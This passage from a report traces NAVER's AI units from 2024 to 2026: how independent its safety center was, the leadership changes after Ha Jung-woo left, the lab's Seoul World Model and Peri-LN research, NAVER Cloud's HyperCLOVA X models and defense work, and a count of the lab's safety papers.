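The restructuring may have left the center with more competition for Choi's attention, although it still reported directly to her. In January, reporting directly to her had been unusual, because much of the business did so through the heads of the CICs. From April, she also oversaw the former CIC businesses directly.

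### How independent was the center?

Reporting to Choi had a clear advantage. As head of a unit at the parent company, Ha could take any problem with HyperCLOVA X to Choi. If the center had been part of NAVER Cloud, which sold HyperCLOVA X, he would have had to go to that company's chief executive, Kim Yu-won.

Ha's second job made this a weaker safeguard than it looks. He was also an executive of NAVER Cloud, which would have lost sales if HyperCLOVA X had been delayed. The center was meant to advance AI as well as make it safer, so he had two reasons to want the model out on time. There is no sign that these reasons influenced him, but NAVER's published rules did nothing to prevent it.

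Still, the arrangement had some merit. Safety staff who know the engineers and understand the model are more likely to find problems, and to find them early enough to fix. In the December release, Ha credited NAVER's safety record to "close collaboration with service planning and development teams". The board, which did not depend on Ha, made the final decisions, but it heard only what the working group chose to pass on. By 2026 NAVER seems to have seen some value in separation. ASF 2.0 says that the AI Safety Center "maintains its independence" while supporting the product teams, and the 2024 framework has no such line about the Future AI Center.

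No public evidence shows that the center ever changed or delayed a release. The closest evidence is NAVER's August 2024 account of its red team, which regularly tested HyperCLOVA X in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence and copyright infringement. NAVER says this work makes its models safer, but it gives no example of a fault the team found and does not say whether the team belonged to the center.

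The quarterly reviews should have left clearer evidence. NAVER called HyperCLOVA X a "frontier AI model" in that same article, so under its own rules it should have assessed the model about four times by the time Ha left in June 2025. It does not appear to have published any of the results. A company can postpone a product without saying why, so the center may have had more effect than the public record suggests. In 2026, NAVER did name a product that had gone through its new safety review, the search service AI Tab. But *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) mentions no resulting change or delay.

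## Research at headquarters and products at NAVER Cloud, mid-2025 to late 2026

On June 15, 2025, President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha Jung-woo as South Korea's first senior presidential secretary for artificial intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI* (2025). The Asia Business Daily reported that Ha became responsible for major AI policies, including a plan to invest 100 trillion won in AI. Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* called him the former head of NAVER Cloud's AI Innovation Center. He had also run the Future AI Center at headquarters, so NAVER had two posts to fill.

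NAVER does not appear to have announced a successor at the Future AI Center. It is also unclear who now runs NAVER AI Lab. Yun Sang-doo led the lab in June 2023 and was still presenting its research at a conference in July 2026, but the conference program does not list job titles.

NAVER continued its safety work, but much of it now belongs to another unit, the AI Safety Center, which NAVER set up nine months after Ha left. The center is "dedicated to AI Safety work across the company", according to NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026). Its work covers both models and services, so it overlaps with the job NAVER gave the Future AI Center in 2024. Lee reported that Song Dae-seop, the AI Safety Policy Leader, presented the new framework in July 2026.

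Yet NAVER still says on its technology page that the Future AI Center studies trustworthy AI with researchers around the world and establishes the company's AI policies. The Future AI Center may have kept the research while the AI Safety Center took over the rules and reviews, or the page may be outdated. It has no date, although it carried company news from July 2026.

### The division of work

The clearest account of the current structure is 이's October 2026 article for ZDNet Korea. AI Lab, in the Future AI Center at headquarters, focuses on mid- and long-term research and academic papers, while NAVER Cloud develops models for particular industries and sells them to businesses.

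이 gives no source for this division, and quotes a NAVER official only on an internship and on HyperCLOVA X. NAVER's technology page lists "Generation Research" and four other research fields under NAVER Cloud, while 이 places the lab's generation team at headquarters. NAVER's list could easily date from the period when the lab belonged to NAVER Cloud, so 이's more recent account is probably right.

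From October 19 to 27, 2026, the lab's generation team took applications for an internship on world models for "physical AI", meaning AI for robots, vehicles and other machines. Interns would help develop a controllable world model, which generates realistic video of a place and changes it in response to actions. If a robot turned left, for example, the model would show what the robot should then see.

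NAVER described this as groundwork for "world action models", which jointly represent a machine's actions and the changes around it. A robot or self-driving car could use one to predict what is about to happen. The official said the internship would also show researchers how a company uses their work, so NAVER expects some practical return from the lab.

### The Seoul World Model

The lab had already built a world model of a real city, the Seoul World Model, which Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) introduced that March in *Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis*. It generates video of a trip through the actual city, using 1.2 million of NAVER's street-view images, according to The Decoder's *Naver's Seoul World Model uses actual Street View data*. Earlier world models generated plausible but imaginary streets.

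The model produces a video in short pieces:

1. It looks up street-view images taken near the current point on the route.
2. It generates the next piece of video from those images and from the video so far.
3. It also looks up an image from farther along the route and uses it as a fixed point to aim for.

A written prompt can change the scene. In the examples that 이 describes, a car is on fire and a monster appears downtown.

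The abstract of *Seoul World Model*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, describes three difficulties with this approach. One is that the cars and pedestrians in an old photograph should not reappear in a new video, so the researchers trained the model on recordings of the same places at different times, which let it separate buildings from things that move. Another is that NAVER's cameras were on vehicles and captured only a limited range of viewpoints, so the researchers added simulated videos to supply the missing angles.

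Finally, small errors build up over a long video until the street no longer looks like the real one. The image from farther along the route corrects for this. The model can follow routes of several hundred meters.

The researchers compared the model with six recent video world models, and it did better on both visual quality and consistency over time. It also worked in Busan and in Ann Arbor, Michigan, without further training. Some of its advantage came from having photographs of the real streets to work from. The results in Busan and Ann Arbor are more informative because they suggest that the model learned a general way of using street images rather than just memorizing Seoul. It would presumably still need street-view images of any new city.

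The paper credits the model to the lab, KAIST and Seoul National University's AI institute. Five of the paper's 13 authors are listed as lab researchers in the lab's own publication list, and at least four others, including Seo, were at KAIST. Two of the five, Yun and Jin-Hwa Kim, also list the Seoul institute as an affiliation, which may be most of that university's connection to the project. NAVER's contribution included a huge collection of street images from its map service, which few universities have.

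In July 2026, Kim, Yun and colleagues presented the model in a NAVER talk at ICML. By then the company had commercial plans for the idea. In June, 김 (2026) reported in *네이버, 엔비디아 기술로 AI 고도화* that NAVER would use Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models, to simulate cities and the industrial sites where robots work. In a July press release, NAVER said it was developing "a Seoul World Model" on Cosmos with its own street-view data. The name and the data suggest that it was building on the lab's research, but NAVER did not say which unit was doing the work.

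Other parts of NAVER were also working on physical AI, so the lab was not an obvious choice to turn the model into a product. NAVER had created a task force called R-TF in October 2025 to develop and commercialize new technologies, including physical AI, according to The Korea Times (2025). Seok Sang-ok, chief executive of the robotics subsidiary NAVER LABS, led it. NAVER Cloud also had a physical AI project with the software company Konan Technology. The two-way split between headquarters and NAVER Cloud is therefore too simple, at least for physical AI.

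### NAVER Cloud's models and customers

NAVER Cloud continued to develop HyperCLOVA X. NAVER (2025) announced two new versions on December 29, 2025, both free to download:

- HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni learned from text, images and audio together from the start, and can generate and edit images.
- HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think reasons through a problem before it answers, and can also use images, speech and software tools. It achieved the top grade in every main subject of South Korea's college entrance exam, reading the questions directly from images.

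In the announcement, NAVER credits NAVER Cloud and quotes Sung Nakho, head of its Hyperscale AI organization, but doesn't mention the lab. The technical credits for an earlier model also go to NAVER Cloud, with no mention of the lab. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) notes that some contributors did the work "while at NAVER Cloud", which implies that the others were still there. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) cites that report as the work of the "NAVER Cloud HyperCLOVA X Team".

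In 2021, by contrast, the paper on the original HyperCLOVA had five authors from the lab. There may have been some overlap in 2025 as well, since a contributor to HyperCLOVA X THINK and a lab researcher are both named Gayoung Lee, but they could be two people.

NAVER Cloud made the two December models for a government contest to develop Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built. According to Chiang (2026), in *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles*, NAVER had fallen short in the contest by August 7, 2026, and saw defense as its next source of growth. The setback was mainly NAVER Cloud's, since it had led the project.

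The defense push had begun by June 1, when NAVER Cloud was due to launch a task force under its chief executive, Kim Yu-won. Citing industry sources, 강 (2026) reported in *네이버클라우드, 국방AX 전담 조직 신설* that it was NAVER's first AI unit solely for defense. The task force combined model development with business development and marketing, and planned to send engineers to adapt the software at military sites. 강 attributed the timing to the large number of military AI contracts expected that year. Chiang connected the push to the lost contest, and both explanations are plausible.

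Also in June, NAVER Cloud released HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a small model for drones, tactical vehicles and other equipment with little computing power. This work differs from the lab's research because the customer's equipment limits the model's size, and its developers work alongside the people who sell it.

In September 2026, NAVER Cloud won a government project to develop a cybersecurity model, beating a group led by SK Telecom. The government planned to lend it up to 256 Nvidia B200 processors for ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The science ministry praised the breadth of NAVER Cloud's 32-member consortium, which included major universities and research organizations. The company evidently did not need the lab's help to find academic partners.

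NAVER's own services also use the HyperCLOVA X technology. When NAVER fully launched its search service AI Tab in June 2026, it used a specialized model based on HyperCLOVA X and adjusted the model's size and structure to make it faster. This doesn't establish whether people at headquarters or at NAVER Cloud did the work.

NAVER also turned to Nvidia for help with HyperCLOVA X. The companies planned joint research on several stages of training, and NAVER would use Nvidia's Nemotron models to improve its own. An unnamed person in the Korean AI industry told 김 that the arrangement could weaken NAVER's ability to build models independently.

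### Peri-LN and other shared research

Researchers at the lab and NAVER Cloud still work together. In 2025, ICML accepted one of their joint papers, *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Six of its ten authors were at NAVER Cloud, including two who were also at KAIST. Three others were only at KAIST, and one, Dongyoon Han, was at NAVER AI Lab.

The paper is about how to keep the training of a large language model stable. Such a model passes text, in the form of numbers, through a long stack of layers. Each layer does a calculation and adds the result to the numbers it received. Over many layers the numbers can become enormous, or the signal that tells the model how to improve can fade away. Designers prevent this with layer normalization (LN), a step that rescales the numbers to a standard range. They have to decide where in the layer to put it:

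| Design | Output of a layer that receives x | Behavior during training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Norm(x + Module(x)) | The numbers stay level, but the learning signal can fade |
| Pre-LN | x + Module(Norm(x)) | The learning signal is stronger, but the numbers can grow exponentially |
| Peri-LN | x + Norm(Module(Norm(x))) | The numbers grow roughly in a straight line |

"Module" is the layer's calculation and "Norm" is the rescaling. Under Pre-LN, a calculation that produces a huge result adds all of it to x, and every later layer inherits it. Peri-LN rescales the result first, so each layer adds about the same amount of variation, β₀:

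Var(xₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(xₗ) + β₀

Google's Gemma 2 and the open model OLMo 2 already used this design, but their developers had not examined closely why it worked. Kim and colleagues named it, analyzed it mathematically and tested it against the alternatives. They trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens each, repeating the training from five random starting points.

At 1.5 billion parameters, Peri-LN averaged 56.6 on five standard tests, compared with 53.7 for Pre-LN and 45.5 for Post-LN. At 400 million, the scores were 51.6, 49.7 and 42.5. The averages leave out training runs that broke down, which probably makes the less stable designs look better than they are. The largest model in the study had only 3.2 billion parameters, a tenth the size of HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, and instability is often worse in larger models.

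NAVER Cloud has an interest in this research because a failed training run wastes expensive computing time. It also employs people to do such research. In the NAVER interview *Technology that opens a new world* (2024), Yoo Kang-min describes a Foundation Research team that tests new techniques for HyperCLOVA X. At the time, these included ways for the model to improve itself with spare computing capacity and ways to transfer knowledge from a large model to a smaller one.

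After a doctorate in computer science, Yoo joined NAVER in July 2020, in what Yoo calls "NAVER's AI Lab". NAVER did not announce the lab until that October, so Yoo was probably using the later name for CLOVA AI Research. Yoo also worked with a chatbot team to apply research to services. The Foundation Research team was part of the HyperCLOVA project from the start. In January 2023, as ChatGPT gained Korean users, Yoo persuaded colleagues to set up a task force to make NAVER's own model follow instructions.

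NAVER tagged the interview "NAVER Cloud". Yoo is very likely the Kang Min Yoo whom the Peri-LN paper lists as one of its two corresponding authors, with an address at NAVER Cloud. If so, a researcher who started in the lab later did research for the product company. NAVER Cloud's research is mostly about improving HyperCLOVA X, while the lab can choose subjects unrelated to the model.

Some of the lab's research is nevertheless useful for HyperCLOVA X. KVzip, on which Yun is the only author listed as being from the lab, compresses the working memory a language model builds up as it reads a long text. In a December 2025 press release, NAVER said KVzip cut memory use by up to a factor of four and doubled speed without making answers worse. That would reduce the cost of running almost any large language model.

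### What the lab publishes

As of June 8, 2026, NAVER AI Lab's public list of its papers had 49 entries for 2024, 29 for 2025 and 16 for the first part of 2026. The apparent drop of 41 percent from 2024 to 2025 may be partly due to record-keeping. The list omits the Seoul World Model, which had been online since March, possibly because the list consists of conference papers. It does include MMRefine, a 2025 paper whose authors all came from NAVER Cloud or another company. Many entries don't give every author's affiliation, so the list doesn't show exactly how many papers the lab helped write.

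Even so, the lab and NAVER Cloud often work together. At least six of the 29 papers listed for 2025 have authors from both. Besides Peri-LN, these include a method for improving mathematical reasoning in language models and a study of what public agencies expect from health-monitoring chatbots.

Human-computer interaction has become one of the lab's main subjects. Six of the lab's papers for 2024 are from CHI, the field's leading conference, as are eight for 2025 and eight for 2026. Young-Ho Kim, a lab researcher, is an author of all 22. Several are about tools for people whom ordinary software serves badly. AACessTalk, for example, helps autistic children who speak very little to communicate with their parents, and won a best paper award in 2025. CHI papers make up half of the 2026 list, but this is misleading because the conference takes place in spring and several large machine learning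 conferences come later in the year.

Most of the other 2026 papers are about images and video. Some present methods for generating consistent views of an object or scene from different angles, a task closely related to world models. Another studies the use of image generators to help control robots.

The number of safety papers depends on the definition. On a narrow one, a paper counts if its title is about harmful output, unfair treatment of groups, privacy, or "unlearning", which means making a trained model forget something. A broader definition also includes alignment with people's values or preferences, watermarks and other ways to identify AI models or their output, and how well a model judges its own uncertainty. Going by titles alone, the totals are:

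| Year | Papers listed | Safety papers, narrow definition | Safety papers, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 49 | 4 | 10 |
| 2025 | 29 | 4 | 6 |
| 2026, to June 8 | 16 | 2 | 2 |

Safety has been a steady but small part of the lab's work, at about a tenth of the papers on the narrow definition. The percentages are rough, because titles don't always show a paper's main subject and one or two papers more or less would change the figures considerably. The 2025 papers include *Leaky Thoughts*, on how reasoning models expose private information, and a paper on a method that steers image generators away from harmful pictures without retraining them.

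The broad count fell partly because the lab published less on language models. Hwaran Lee, who worked on the bias dataset KoBBQ, has eight papers on the 2024 list, two on the 2025 list and none on the 2026 list.

NAVER uses the word "safety" more loosely. In the December 2025 release, it put three of its ten papers at the NeurIPS conference under "controllability and safety". Only one of them, the method for avoiding harmful pictures, meets the narrow definition. Another makes generated images match the user's request more closely, and the third is about whether website owners can get AI search tools to favor their content. Four of the ten papers, including KVzip, are on the lab's list, but NAVER presented all ten as the work of "TEAM NAVER" and had a NAVER Cloud representative comment on them.

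None of the 94 titles on the lab's list is about people losing control of AI, the danger that NAVER had promised in its 2024 safety framework to check for regularly.
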